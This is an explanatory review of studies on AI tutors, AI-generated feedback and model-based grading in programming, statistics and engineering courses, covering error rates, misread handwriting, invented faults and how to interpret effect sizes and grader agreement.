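# AI tutors and AI feedback in engineering and computing courses: accuracy, harms and student outcomes

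## How AI tutors and feedback tools work in technical courses

AI tutors and AI feedback tools use a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, to help students with coursework. The model produces text and code in reply to a request and can often read images too. Most of these tools serve programming courses, and tools for engineering subjects such as circuit analysis came later. An introductory course may have several hundred students and only a few teaching assistants, while an AI tool can answer a student's question in seconds, even late at night. However, the answer may be wrong, or it may be right but do the student's thinking for them.

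An AI tutor explains, questions or guides students in conversation. *Leveraging RAG-Enhanced LLMs for Engineering Education* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical one used in two electrical and computer engineering courses. It checks homework, takes students through a problem from the start, answers questions about concepts and sends the instructor a summary of common sticking points. AI feedback is narrower and consists of the comments, hints or marks that a model produces on a student's own work, with or without a conversation. Autograders, many of which contain no language model, mark submitted work automatically, usually by running code against a set of tests and sometimes by classifying written answers.

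In practice the categories overlap. *ITAS* (2026), a tutoring system for quantum computing, uses a model as its autograder but keeps it separate from the tutor, because the autograder decides whether work passes rather than helping the student. A system can also do one job better than another. In *Mark My Works Autograder for Programming Courses*, Qiu, Azimi and Lensky (2026) combined automatic tests with model-written explanations in a 191-student engineering course. The AI's technical comments were more detailed than the human graders', but its scores on 79 submissions did not correlate significantly with theirs.

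Automatic help is much older than language models. A compiler message reports that a program breaks the language's rules, and roughly where, but doesn't address what the student was trying to do. Rule-based tutors, such as Andes for physics, could follow a student's reasoning only within rules that experts had written by hand. Chen, Xie and colleagues (2025) note in *WIP*, a work-in-progress paper on their own circuit tutor, that the rules kept such systems free of errors but limited students to filling in blanks, so they couldn't write out solutions freely or ask their own questions. Writing the rules also took a great deal of labour. AutoTutor, an early conversational tutor, needed hand-written teaching moves, subject knowledge and feedback, according to *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026). *A Survey of Automated Programming Hint Generation* (2019) covers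 other tools, which drew their hints from earlier students' programs or from hints that teachers had written in advance. Language models let students ask any question in their own words, but nobody checks the answers before students see them.

### One failing program, step by step

Suppose students have to write a program that checks whether a word is a palindrome, meaning it reads the same forwards and backwards. One student turns the word into a list of letters, reverses the list and compares the result with the original. But the reversing function changes the original list instead of a copy, so the program compares the reversed list with itself and counts every word as a palindrome. In *Automating Human Tutor-Style Programming Feedback*, Phung, Pădurean and colleagues (2023) took this error from a real student's program and ran it through their own hint generator.

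The autograder first runs the program on inputs that the instructor has chosen and compares the output with the right answers. For the input "hq", the program should return 0, for no, but it returns 1. No compiler message appears because the program is valid Python. In the introductory course studied in *A Classroom Study of LLM-Generated Feedback Intervention in Introductory Programming* (Heickal and Lan, 2026), every submission received pass or fail results like these, and some of the failing submissions also received help from a model.

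Next the software, rather than the student, builds a prompt, the text that goes to the model. Heickal and Lan's system sent the problem description, the student's code and fixed instructions to give a brief hint about why the code fails, keep to one important issue and suggest no code changes. Phung and colleagues added the failing test and a repaired version of the program, which the model had produced in an earlier step. They did so because the models of 2023 were poor at working out what a program does when it runs, and comparing the repair with the original shows where the fault lies.

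The model then writes its hint. In the palindrome case, the hint was to consider what Python does with a list passed to a function. Phung and colleagues count a hint as good only if it is correct, informative and easy to understand, and leaves the student to work out the fix.

Some tools filter the model's output before the student sees it. Phung and colleagues use a second, weaker model to stand in for the student, and release a hint only if its explanation seems likely to help that model. Their system released hints for a little over 70% of faulty programs and gave none for the rest. About 95% of the released hints were good. *EduGuard* (2026), a programming tutor, filters out responses that give too much away. When a student asked for the full code of a lab exercise, the system blocked the solution and set the next small step instead.

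Instead of a hint, some students in Heickal and Lan's course received a test case that a model had written to make their program fail. In 24% of cases, the reference solution failed the test too, so the test's expected answer was wrong. The course did not filter out these faulty tests, which it could have done by running the reference solution on each one beforehand.

Finally the student edits the program and resubmits, as often as they like in that course, and the tests run again.

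### Course grounding

A model that knows Python in general does not know what this lecturer covered in week four. It may recommend a technique that the class has not met, or use different terms from the slides. Course grounding is the usual remedy: the system retrieves passages from the course's own materials and gives them to the model before it answers. (The technical name is retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.)

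Groher, Heissenberger and Vierhauser (2026), in *Design and Deployment of a Course-Aware AI Tutor*, built a course-aware tutor for a first-year Python course for business students. Slides, annotated code examples and assignment texts are kept in a vector store, a database that holds each passage as a list of numbers so that passages with similar meanings have similar numbers. When a student asks a question, the system converts it into numbers too, finds the closest passages and adds them to the prompt. A component called the prompt manager can also add the task description and the code on the student's screen. The tutor uses the language model without retraining it. Moodle, the university's learning platform, marks submitted assignments separately by running its own tests.

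Similarity search sometimes fetches the wrong passage, so Chen and colleagues' circuit tutor looks up each problem's documents by problem number in a structured database. This guarantees the right match, but someone has to prepare every entry by hand. They also instruct the model in its prompts not to reveal the reference solutions it is given.

Grounding gives the model relevant material but cannot ensure that the model uses it correctly. The tutor in Chen and colleagues' course had access to problem-specific documents, yet one student complained that it had marked an answer as incorrect even though the answer matched the one the tutor itself gave as correct.

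### A photographed circuit solution

With engineering homework, an AI tool must first read the student's handwritten work. For a circuit problem, a student hands in handwritten equations and a sketch of the circuit with arrows for the currents. In spring 2025, Chen and colleagues had to ask their students to type everything out because the model they used, GPT-4o, could not read circuit diagrams reliably.

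Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *EDU-CIRCUIT-HW*, tested a pipeline that starts with an image of the student's work. One model transcribes the writing word for word and describes the diagram in ordinary sentences, stating which components are connected and what the student has written beside them. A second model receives the transcription but not the image, along with the problem, a reference solution and a rubric. It deducts points for wrong equations, faulty method, missing units, arithmetic slips and missing steps.

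Any misreading therefore reaches the grader as if the student had written it. Sun and colleagues found examples in which 20000 became "2a000" and a voltage lost its minus sign. The student may then lose points for an invented fault, an error that the feedback reports but the work does not contain. Many misreadings don't affect the grade because they fall on parts of the page that the rubric ignores, so a correct grade is poor evidence of a correct reading. The pipeline rechecks solutions that lost points, searches them for known patterns of misreading and passes doubtful ones to a teaching assistant. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the reader, it passed on 3.3% of solutions.

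### Correct, well taught, learned

Evaluating an AI tutor involves three questions: whether its feedback is correct, whether it behaves as a good teacher would, and whether the student learns. Each question needs a different kind of evidence, and a good answer to one does not settle the others.

In an invented example, students must average a list of marks, and several of them start the loop one place too late, so the marks 4, 6 and 8 give 14/3, about 4.7, instead of 6. An AI tutor replies with the corrected line of code, which is accurate but poor teaching. Ana pastes the line in, passes the tests and makes the same mistake the following week. Researchers call this pedagogical harm, meaning damage caused by how the tutor responds, even when what it says is true. Ben gets the same reply but works through it on paper to see why it works, and he never makes the mistake again.

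A different tutor asks Carla which marks her loop adds up, as a good teacher would, but then tells her that Python numbers the first item in a list 1, when it is actually 0. This confirms her misconception. Dev gets the same question without the false remark but ignores it, changes numbers until the tests pass and learns nothing.

Most research on AI tutors does not measure learning. Adak and colleagues sorted 88 studies of conversational tutors by the strongest claim about students that each could support. Of these, 76 had evidence about the quality of the teaching or stronger evidence. Ten measured learning in real students, and one tested whether the learning lasted or carried over to new material. Many of the 88 were not designed to measure learning, so the low count is not a criticism of the individual studies, but it leaves very little evidence about whether students learn from these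 tutors.

Some studies examine what students do after they receive feedback. *Exploring How Multiple Levels of GPT-Generated Programming Hints Support or Disappoint Novices* (2024) found that 78% of the hints that experts rated as high-quality moved students forward. *The Missing Evaluation Axis* (2026) compares each submission with the next one to see whether the student used the feedback and, if so, whether they applied it correctly. Student satisfaction is a separate measure, and *A didactical-driven teacher assistant for a dimensional modeling course* (2026) lists it apart from both the quality of the answers and measurable learning.

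### With the AI and without it

Assisted performance is how well students do while the AI is available. Unassisted performance, the usual measure of learning, is how well they do later without it.

Suppose students with an AI tutor solve nine out of ten exercises, and students without one solve seven. A week later, both groups take a test without AI and average six out of ten. The tutor helped students solve more exercises but didn't raise their test scores. Researchers who measured only the exercises would have reported that the tutor was a success.

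Heickal and Lan found that students who received hints were more likely to end up with a working program. These students had help, though, and the researchers acknowledge that their measures do not cover retention, understanding or transfer to new problems. Testing students without help on the same afternoon would not be enough to show lasting learning either, because Adak and colleagues found that immediate success does not always match lasting learning.

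### How to read the numbers

Suppose 40 students choose to use an AI tutor and 40 do not, and the users average 67 on the exam while the others average 60. If the users were already seven points ahead last term, the tutor may have added nothing. Random assignment, such as tossing a coin for each student, addresses this problem because chance then spreads strong and weak students across both groups. Many courses can only assign whole class sections at random. With four sections of 50 students, that means four random assignments instead of 200, so one gifted instructor can skew the result.

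**SD effects.** A gain of five points means little until one knows how widely the scores spread. The standard deviation (SD) measures that spread, and an SD effect divides the gain by it:

SD effect = (average with the tutor − average without it) / SD

The What Works Clearinghouse (2022), which reviews education research for the US Department of Education, gives a worked example with group averages of 59.12 and 54.34 and a standard deviation of 11.94. Dividing the 4.78-point difference by the standard deviation gives an effect size of 0.40, which would move a student from the 50th percentile of the comparison group to the 66th. On a test with twice the spread, the same difference would give an effect size of 0.20. Effects also tend to be larger on tests that researchers write to fit the lesson than on broad exams, and in very large school trials they are mostly below 0.1.

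**Confidence intervals.** The Clearinghouse's example has only 80 students, so chance can affect the estimate considerably. The standard error, which measures this chance variation, is 0.22. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side of the estimate, here from −0.03 to 0.83. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) explains that, over many valid studies, 95% of such intervals would contain the true effect, but that 95% is not the probability that this particular interval does.

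The interval includes zero, so researchers would call the result "not significant". This does not show that the tutor had no effect, although readers often think it does, and Greenland and colleagues list that reading among the common mistakes. An effect of 0.80 fits these data as well as an effect of zero does, and 80 students are too few to tell the two apart. A trial with 10,000 students and an interval from −0.03 to 0.05 would also be "not significant", but readers of that trial could fairly conclude that any effect was small.

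## Expert checks of feedback on code and written answers

An expert can check feedback before any student acts on it. The expert lists the faults in a student's work and compares them with the faults the feedback mentions. For programming feedback, researchers often reduce this comparison to three yes-or-no measures, which Koutcheme, Hellas and colleagues (2024) define in *Open Source Language Models Can Provide Feedback*. Completeness means the feedback mentions every real fault, perceptivity means it mentions at least one, and selectivity means it mentions no nonexistent faults.

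Suppose a student has to count the passing marks in a list, where 50 is a pass, and writes this in Python:

```
def passes(marks):
    count = 0
    for m in marks:
        if m > 50:
            count = count + 1
        return count
```

The program has two bugs. The comparison should be `>= 50`, because a mark of exactly 50 is a pass. The last line is also indented too far, so the function returns after checking only one mark. An AI tutor replies that the `return` line belongs outside the loop and that the student forgot to set `count` to zero. The comment about `return` is right. The comment about `count` is an invented fault, because the program's second line already sets it to zero. The wrong comparison is a missed fault, because the tutor doesn't mention it. The student moves the `return` line, looks for a mistake that isn't there, and still gets 1 instead of 2 for the marks 40, 50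 and 70.

Other replies to the same program would score as follows:

| Faults the reply names | Complete | Perceptive | Selective |
|---|---|---|---|
| `return` and comparison | yes | yes | yes |
| `return` only | no | yes | yes |
| `return` and `count` | no | yes | no |
| `return`, comparison and `count` | yes | yes | no |
| `count` only | no | no | no |

Selectivity means little on its own, because an empty reply would count as selective. Complete feedback isn't always desirable, because a good hint often names one real fault and leaves the rest for later. Such a hint only has to be perceptive and selective.

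### From GPT-3.5 to newer models

*Exploring the Responses of Large Language Models to Beginner Programmers' Help Requests* (Hellas, Koutcheme and colleagues, 2023) tested two OpenAI models, Codex and GPT-3.5, on requests from an open online course in the Dart programming language at Aalto University in Finland. Students whose code failed the course's tests could press a button to ask the staff for help. The researchers sampled 150 of these requests, ten from each of 15 exercises, and the teacher in charge of the course listed 275 faults in the students' programs before the models answered.

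Codex did badly in a first comparison on 30 requests, finding every fault in only 13% of the programs, so the main analysis used GPT-3.5. Across all 150 requests, GPT-3.5 found at least one real fault in 82% of programs and every fault in 55%, and it invented at least one fault in 48%. (The abstract gives 90%, 57% and 40%, which come from the 30 requests.)

One student's loop ran backwards through a list but started one place past the end. GPT-3.5 identified this correctly, then advised the student to delete a closing brace that did not exist. Results varied a lot between exercises. When students had to print the difference between two numbers, nine of the ten responses contained an invented fault. When they had to print a list in reverse order, GPT-3.5 found every fault in the ten programs but also invented a fault in four of them. Most responses sounded confident, including those that were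 completely wrong, so students could not have used the tone to tell good advice from bad.

*Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (Chen, Haldar and colleagues, 2026) summarises two other checks from that period, which had similar results. Balse and colleagues had GPT-3.5 explain the errors in 30 Python programs. It identified at least one real error in 28 of them, but half of its explanations contained an incorrect statement. Estévez-Ayres and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, a Google model, 52 Java programs in which several processes run at once. The models often caught nearly all the real timing faults, but at most 44% of the faults they reported were real. About two thirds of the programs had no timing faults.

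In *Evaluating Language Models for Generating and Judging Programming Feedback*, Koutcheme, Hellas and colleagues (2024) graded by hand the feedback from eight models on 57 short Python programs, each with one known bug. GPT-4o explained the bug correctly in 98% of cases, up from 84% for GPT-3.5. Selectivity, the share of explanations that included nothing they should have left out, rose only from 35% to 44%.

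GPT-4o scored far better in *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), in which human experts labeled the comments that six models made on 366 faulty Python programs. The programs came from a high school, though the exercises resemble those of a first university course. The experts accepted 93.5% of GPT-4o's comments as valid. Across the six models, the share ranged from 86.5% (GPT-4) to 95.4% (Claude 3 Opus).

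Most of the gap between 44% and 93.5% probably comes from how the two studies counted. Koutcheme and colleagues failed a whole explanation for one stray remark, while Jain and colleagues counted each comment separately. In Jain and colleagues' study, GPT-4o made 1,019 comments, nearly three per program, and 66 of them were wrong. If each wrong comment fell on a different program, 18% of the programs would have received one. Jain and colleagues also accepted true but unnecessary comments as valid, and about a fifth of GPT-4o's comments were of this kind. In Koutcheme and colleagues' study, such a comment usually meant that the explanation was not rated selective. The share of replies containing something false is what matters to a student, and for GPT-4o it was at most 18% in Jain and colleagues' study and at most 56% in Koutcheme and colleagues' study.

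*Evaluating LLMs for Answering Student Questions in Introductory Programming Courses* (Van Mullem, Mesuere and Dawyndt, 2026) is the newest comparable study and tests a more recent model. It uses 170 real questions from a Python course, each with a reference answer written by an expert. One student, for example, had converted angles to radians without storing the results, and the expert explained that the values must go into a variable. A language model then scored each new answer from 0 to 5 by how well it covered the reference answer's teaching points. Gemini 3 Flash scored higher than the answers that the course's educators had originally given under time pressure. This method mainly tests completeness rather than selectivity, so the scores are weak evidence about invented faults. None of the human counts of invented faults in these studies cover models newer than 2024.

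### A statistics exam with the answers supplied

*Can We Trust LLMs as a Tutor for Our Students?* (Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch, 2025) found that GPT-4 made errors in its feedback even when it was given the correct answer. In January 2024, 70 students in an introductory statistics course at LMU Munich took a 38-task mock exam on a platform that sent each answer to GPT-4, together with the task, the correct solution and the scoring guidelines. Of the 2,389 pieces of feedback GPT-4 produced, 167 (6.99%) contained at least one error.

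Two tasks account for 64 of the 167 errors, and thirteen tasks produced none. One of the two relied on a new table from the previous task, but the feedback kept using data from earlier tasks, so it was wrong for 34 students. In the other, a variable recorded only whether a household had children, and 30 pieces of feedback treated it as the number of children. A teacher who had tried each task on a few sample answers beforehand would probably have caught both problems.

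Herklotz and colleagues distinguish errors that a student would probably notice from silent ones. Ten students answered that people spend 0.3021 euros more on holidays for each extra euro of income. GPT-4 marked this wrong and gave 30 cents as the right figure, because the sample solution used cents. Such wrong rejections are frustrating, but most students would see that the two amounts are practically the same. A silent error is a fluent but wrong explanation of a concept. For example, eight pieces of feedback confused ordinal variables, whose categories have an order, with nominal ones, whose categories have none. A first-term student has little reason to doubt such an explanation. Herklotz and colleagues consider silent errors more worrying, although they did not test what students went on to believe.

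The 7% figure depends heavily on one reader. The author who grades the course's real exam read all 2,389 pieces of feedback, and a second author checked only those the first had flagged, which could remove false alarms but not catch errors the first had missed. However, they defined errors broadly, including anything that might confuse a beginner. The follow-up, *Beyond Correctness* (Ippisch, Herklotz and colleagues, 2025), switched to GPT-4o and added a second exam with 25 students, but it measured which kinds of feedback the model gave, so it doesn't provide a new error rate.

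An error rate of 7% per comment also sounds smaller than it is for a student, who receives many comments. In the mock exam, each student received about 34:

2,389 / 70 ≈ 34 comments per student

167 / 70 ≈ 2.4 comments with errors per student

If errors struck at random, the chance of a student meeting at least one would be

1 − (1 − 0.07)^34 ≈ 0.92

Over a term with ten exercise sheets of the same length, a student would receive 340 comments, of which about 24 would contain errors. Even at an error rate of 1%, the student could expect three or four such comments and would have a 97% chance of receiving at least one.

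Feedback on wrong answers contained an error about 11% of the time, compared with 2.6% for feedback on right answers. At those rates, a student who got 10 of 34 tasks wrong would receive about 1.7 errors, and one who got 24 wrong would receive about 2.9. The students who most need the feedback therefore receive the most errors, and they are probably the least able to spot them.

### Project reports and short answers

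Open-ended assignments have no answer key to guide feedback. In *On Assessing the Faithfulness of LLM-generated Feedback on Student Assignments* (2024), Jia, Cui and colleagues used 484 project reports from a graduate software course, each with the instructor's comments. They trained BART, a small language model, on 434 reports and had it write feedback on the other 50. ChatGPT-4 wrote feedback on the same 50 after being shown five examples. People who compared the feedback with the reports judged that 27.1% of BART's content and 23.5% of ChatGPT-4's was hallucinated, meaning that the report contradicted or did not support it.

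BART's comments more often contradicted the report, such as a comment that the test plan was missing when the student had included one. ChatGPT-4 more often made comments that couldn't be checked against the report, such as a complaint about small text in the student's screenshots when the input contained no images. The rates aren't directly comparable with the 7% from the statistics exam, because the models, tasks and definitions of an error all differ.

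Human markers make mistakes too, so an error rate is easier to interpret beside theirs. Chen, Haldar and colleagues compared OpenAI's o1, a model from late 2024, with nine teaching assistants in an introductory Python course. Students had described in plain English what a short piece of code does, and the assistants and o1 commented on 90 of their answers. Three researchers, who didn't know who had written each comment, gave it up to two points on each of five criteria:

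- acknowledging what the student got right
- identifying at least one flaw
- giving useful guidance
- keeping the answer hidden
- sounding like a conversation

The model averaged 8.5 out of 10, while the assistants' averages ranged from 6.0 to 9.6, and only two scored higher than the model. The best assistant was a co-instructor of the course. The weakest typically wrote "Incorrect answer" and then gave the solution, which loses points under this rubric. The model was also more consistent, with 79% of its comments scoring 8 or more, compared with 62% of the assistants'. The assistants had no special training for the task, but they also had no deadline, so the comparison seems reasonably fair to them.

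However, the rubric does not measure accuracy, and it has no separate criterion for invented faults. A comment earns full marks for identification if it clearly states one or more critical errors, and no marks if it labels something correct as wrong. It is unclear how to score a comment that does both, like the tutor's reply about `return` and `count`.

### How far to trust the graders

Experts often disagree about feedback. Researchers usually measure their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for the matches that two graders would produce by chance:

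kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa measures how much graders agree beyond chance, with 1 meaning perfect agreement and 0 meaning no better than chance. Graders who agree on 75% of cases when chance alone would give 52% have a kappa of 0.48.

The two expert programmers who graded GPT-4o's explanations had an agreement score of 0.54 on a trial batch. They resolved their differences and then divided the remaining work, so most grades rest on one person's judgement. After three rounds of practice, Chen, Haldar and colleagues' three raters reached 0.55 to 0.58 on total scores, but only 0.44 to 0.46 on whether a comment identified a flaw. Jia and colleagues' annotators agreed more closely, at 0.69, when labelling hallucinated sentences. Small differences between systems, such as a few percentage points of selectivity, therefore deserve little weight.

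Careful human grading is also slow. Jain and colleagues estimate that labelling five models' comments took 200 hours of work. Reviewers in a hurry may skip steps. In *ValiAssist* (Tang, Abulikemu and colleagues, 2026), people with teaching experience decided on 30% of AI messages without interacting with the student's code. Many researchers therefore use a model to grade feedback, as Heickal and Lan did with GPT-4.1 to rate 442 hints.

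A model judge can make the same mistakes as the model it judges. To decide whether feedback found every bug in a program, the judge has to find every bug itself. If it misses the wrong comparison in the marks program, it will pass feedback that misses it too. If it also misreads the program as never setting `count`, it will accept feedback that reports this nonexistent fault.

Koutcheme and colleagues tested a GPT-4 judge on GPT-3.5's responses to the 150 Dart requests. The human expert rated 82 responses as complete, but GPT-4 rated 113 as complete, including about half of those the expert rated incomplete. The two agreed on 75% of the responses, which gives the kappa of 0.48 in the example above. GPT-4 also judged that 99% of its own feedback met all three measures. That figure is poor evidence of quality, because GPT-4 would not detect a mistake in its feedback if it made the same mistake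 when judging.

Jain and colleagues tested 14 model judges. Most accepted more than 96% of valid comments but typically caught fewer than 25% of invalid ones. This weakness barely lowers overall accuracy because invalid comments are rare. If 75 of 1,000 comments are invalid, about the share that the human experts found, a judge that accepts 96% of the valid comments and catches 25% of the invalid ones agrees with the experts on roughly 907. A program that approved every comment would agree with them on 925. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid comments, at 53.5%, but it also rejected about one valid comment in six.

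Model judges may also favour their own writing. When o1 rated the comments in Chen, Haldar and colleagues' study, it scored its own comments higher than the human raters did and the teaching assistants' comments lower. Using a different model as the judge may not remove this bias. Chen, Haldar and colleagues cite research suggesting that model judges give higher scores to text that is more predictable to them, and models with similar training write in similar ways. *Bias in the Loop* (2026), which examines model judges of code, reports that their verdicts also depend on the model, the task format and the prompt's wording.

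Giving the judge an expert's answer should help, because it no longer has to solve the problem alone. Van Mullem and colleagues gave their judge such an answer, and its score matched an expert's exactly in 55% of cases and came within one point in 92%. But they measured this on the same 100 answers they had used to refine the judge's instructions, so it would probably do somewhat worse on new ones.

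Jain and colleagues found that rejecting a comment whenever at least four of the 14 model judges objected still caught only 31% of invalid comments. They got better results by using human labels for a few models to estimate how lenient each judge was, then correcting for it. This brought the estimated share of valid comments to within 1.2 percentage points of the human figure for each model tested. The correction works for a model's average, which is enough for choosing between models, but it cannot identify which comments are wrong. Koutcheme and colleagues likewise advise against relying on a model judge to approve individual messages before students see them.

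## Accuracy in engineering problems, diagrams and handwritten work

When a student changes a program on an AI tutor's advice, rerunning the course's tests shows whether the advice helped. Engineering homework can't be tested this way, because a solution to a circuit or thermodynamics problem, for example, is usually a handwritten page of equations with a diagram. A marker can compare it with a reference solution, but a correct solution may look quite different.

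Take a 15-volt battery that drives a current i through a 4-ohm resistor and a 2-ohm resistor, one after the other. Kirchhoff's voltage law states that the voltages around a closed loop add up to zero. One student draws the current arrow coming out of the battery's positive terminal and writes:

−15 + 4i + 2i = 0, so i = 2.5 A

Another student draws the arrow the other way round and writes:

15 + 4i + 2i = 0, so i = −2.5 A

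Two students who draw the current arrow in opposite directions on the same circuit can get answers with opposite signs and both be right. The minus sign only means that the current flows against the arrow. An AI tutor that reads the equations but misses the arrows can't tell whether the student with the negative answer has made a sign error. Units cause similar trouble, because missing one letter turns 2.5 mA into 2.5 A, which is a thousand times larger. The tutor has to read the arrows and units correctly before it can reason about the physics.

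### The Wollongong simulation

The ethics committee at the University of Wollongong in Australia hesitated to approve a trial of AI tutors with real students without evidence about the risks. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) 24x7 Tutor*, Nikolic, Vu and colleagues (2026) therefore had three research assistants play the students. All three had tutoring experience and knew the mistakes students usually make.

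The study tested four tutors: ChatGPT-4, ChatGPT-4o, Wolfram GPT (which connects ChatGPT to the Wolfram Alpha calculation engine) and Khan Academy's Tutor Me GPT. The tests covered five randomly chosen topics in each of five engineering and two mathematics subjects. For every topic, an assistant held two conversations with each tutor, first playing an average student who got half the answers wrong, then a struggling student who got all of them wrong. This produced 280 conversations, each at least 20 minutes long. Every conversation began with the same prompt, which told the model to teach by asking questions.

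The assistants scored accuracy from 0 to 4. A conversation without errors scored 4, one with a single minor error scored 3, and one with a few minor errors scored 2. Conversations containing errors with real consequences scored 1 or 0. Nikolic and colleagues required a score of at least 3 to recommend a tutor.

| Field | Subjects | Average accuracy (out of 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Electrical engineering | digital signal processing, electronics, power engineering | at least 3 for every tutor, except 2.5 for Tutor Me on AC circuits |
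| Mathematics | first-year engineering mathematics, second-year mathematics and statistics | mostly 3 or more, but Tutor Me fell below 3 on four topics |
| Mechanical engineering | fluid mechanics, thermodynamics | mostly below 3 |

Even a score of 3 means the student saw an error, and most conversations contained at least one. The differences between the four tutors were not statistically significant, so the study gives no good reason to prefer one for its accuracy.

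The mechanical engineering errors were often serious. Asked for the pressure drop in a water pipe, the tutors got the right answer in only three of eight cases. Some used a valid formula that did not suit the water's speed, and others used the wrong equation altogether. In a thermodynamics problem about the Brayton cycle, which describes a gas turbine, a tutor put temperatures into a formula where the pressures belong. The correct formula for an ideal cycle is

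efficiency = 1 − (P₁/P₂)^((γ−1)/γ)

where P₁ and P₂ are the pressures before and after compression and γ is about 1.4 for air. If the air is compressed to ten times its original pressure, the efficiency is 48%. With temperatures in place of pressures, the same formula gives 17%. Checking the units would not reveal the mistake, because a ratio of two temperatures has no units, and neither does a ratio of two pressures.

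The assistants also rated how well the tutors taught, for example whether they explained clearly and moved on to harder material at a sensible pace. The lowest average was 2.97 out of 4. The tutors taught reasonably well even in the subjects where they made the most errors, so students could not have relied on poor teaching to warn them of errors.

One assistant covered the mechanical subjects, so a stricter marker could explain part of the gap between fields. But the three assistants reviewed one another's conversations, and whether a formula is wrong is not a matter of opinion. The choice of topics probably explains more of the gap. *Prompt Potential* (Nikolic, Heath and colleagues, 2024), an earlier pilot with ChatGPT-4, found almost no errors on two thermodynamics topics, the Rankine cycle and psychrometric charts, but many on integration, a mathematics topic. A lecturer would therefore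 learn more by testing the AI on the course's own topics than by relying on the average for the field.

The pilot also included a strong student who always answered correctly. It covered six topics and three versions of the prompt, or 54 conversations in all. Averaged over the three prompts, the accuracy scores were:

| Topic | Strong student | Average student | Struggling student |
|---|---|---|---|
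| Integration | 2.3 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| Multivariable chain rule | 3.3 | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| Fluid pressure on surfaces | 3.3 | 3.3 | 4.0 |
| Bernoulli's principle | 3.0 | 1.3 | 0.3 |
| Rankine cycle | 3.3 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Psychrometric charts | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| All six | 3.2 | 3.1 | 2.7 |

Overall, the tutor made more errors when the student made errors. The drop in accuracy came from three topics, and on two others the tutor was slightly more accurate with the struggling student. Each score is based on only three conversations, so the pilot is weak evidence on its own. But GPT-4's feedback on the Munich statistics exam showed the same pattern, with errors about four times as common on wrong answers as on right ones. This is likely because the model has to diagnose and correct a wrong answer, which gives it more chances to make a mistake.

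A small slip can also do more damage to a weaker student. In one pilot conversation, ChatGPT-4 worked out the integral of eˣ sin x, which students find by a standard trick. Calling the integral I, two rounds of integration by parts give

I = eˣ sin x − eˣ cos x − I

In one conversation, ChatGPT-4 dropped a minus sign between two lines of working on an equation with the unknown I on both sides. The last term should have been − I, which the student could move to the left before dividing by two to find I. With + I instead, I cancels from both sides and can't be solved for. Nikolic and colleagues expected students with strong algebra to spot the error and less confident students to get stuck. In another conversation, ChatGPT-4 marked a correct answer as wrong and acknowledged the mistake only when the user asked for an explanation.

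Typed chat was a poor medium for diagrams and multi-step maths. In the pilot, ChatGPT-4's engineering diagrams were unreliable, and most of the labels on its drawing of a floodgate were unreadable, so the prompt for the main study banned diagrams. Students also can't easily type several lines of integrals. On a Fourier series problem with three steps, a student might enter only the first result, and all four tutors then tended to write out the rest of the solution without checking what the student had done.

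The main study's conversations took place in the second half of 2024, so the scores are for models that are now about two years old. Experts pretending to be wrong may also behave differently from students who are really confused.

### Reading errors and reasoning errors in circuit homework

Early work on circuit homework avoided having models read handwriting or diagrams. Chen, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Homework Assessment in Circuit Analysis*, collected 283 handwritten solutions to 119 textbook problems at the Georgia Institute of Technology. They used software to convert the handwriting into typed equations and corrected the results by hand. They left out the circuit diagrams and gave the models a reference solution instead. They also excluded Bode plots, the graphs that show how a circuit responds at different frequencies, because the models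 could not read them. The models assessed each solution's completeness, method, final answer, arithmetic and units. GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B did much better than GPT-3.5 Turbo on all five. These models are now outdated, and the study is useful mainly as a record of how much work people had to do to prepare the material for them.

The EDU-CIRCUIT-HW collection contains 1,334 handwritten solutions that Sun and colleagues gathered from 29 students in a circuit analysis course in spring 2025. In its pipeline, one model transcribes each page and another grades the transcription. Experts produced corrected transcriptions for 513 of the solutions, so transcription errors can be separated from reasoning errors. If the grader gives the wrong grade when working from a correct transcription, the error is in its reasoning.

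The first student's solution from the battery example shows the difference. The student wrote −15 + 4i + 2i = 0 and i = 2.5 A, which is correct. If the reading model drops the minus sign, the grader receives:

15 + 4i + 2i = 0, so i = 2.5 A

The grader might then comment that the battery voltage has the wrong sign and that the equation gives −2.5 A. Both comments fit the text the grader received, but the student made neither error. A student who trusts the comments will change a correct equation into a wrong one. Sun and colleagues found real misreadings of this kind, including one that changed −15 to −5 in a loop equation.

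A reasoning error can affect the grade of the second student, who drew the arrow the other way. The reading model transcribes everything correctly, including the arrow, but the grader compares the answer with the reference solution of 2.5 A without accounting for the arrow, and marks −2.5 A as wrong. A sharper scan or a better reading model would have prevented the first student's grading error, but not this one.

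To measure the two effects, Sun and colleagues had GPT-5.1 grade all 513 solutions several times, each time from a different reader's transcriptions. They then compared its grades with an expert's:

| Who transcribed the page | Transcriptions with at least one error | Agreement on whether the solution has a mistake | Agreement on the exact deductions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | none assumed | 89.5% | 74.5% |
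| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.6% | 87.9% | 74.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.5% | 85.6% | 69.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 71.5% | 77.8% | 62.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.7% | 77.6% | 59.8% |

Even with the experts' transcriptions, GPT-5.1 disagreed with the expert's deductions on about a quarter of solutions. Some of this is ordinary disagreement between markers, because a graduate teaching assistant who graded the original pages disagreed with the expert on 19%. When GPT-5.1 read the pages itself, misreadings lowered agreement by another 12.5 percentage points. When Gemini 3 Pro read them instead, misreadings had almost no effect on agreement. So for this grading task, reasoning is the main source of error when the reading model is good.

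The assistant was worse than GPT-5.1 at detecting whether a solution contained a mistake, agreeing with the expert on 83.6% of solutions. When it did detect a mistake, it usually deducted the right points. GPT-5.1 more often detected that a solution was wrong but deducted points for the wrong thing. This is the worse failure in a tutor, because students need to know what to fix.

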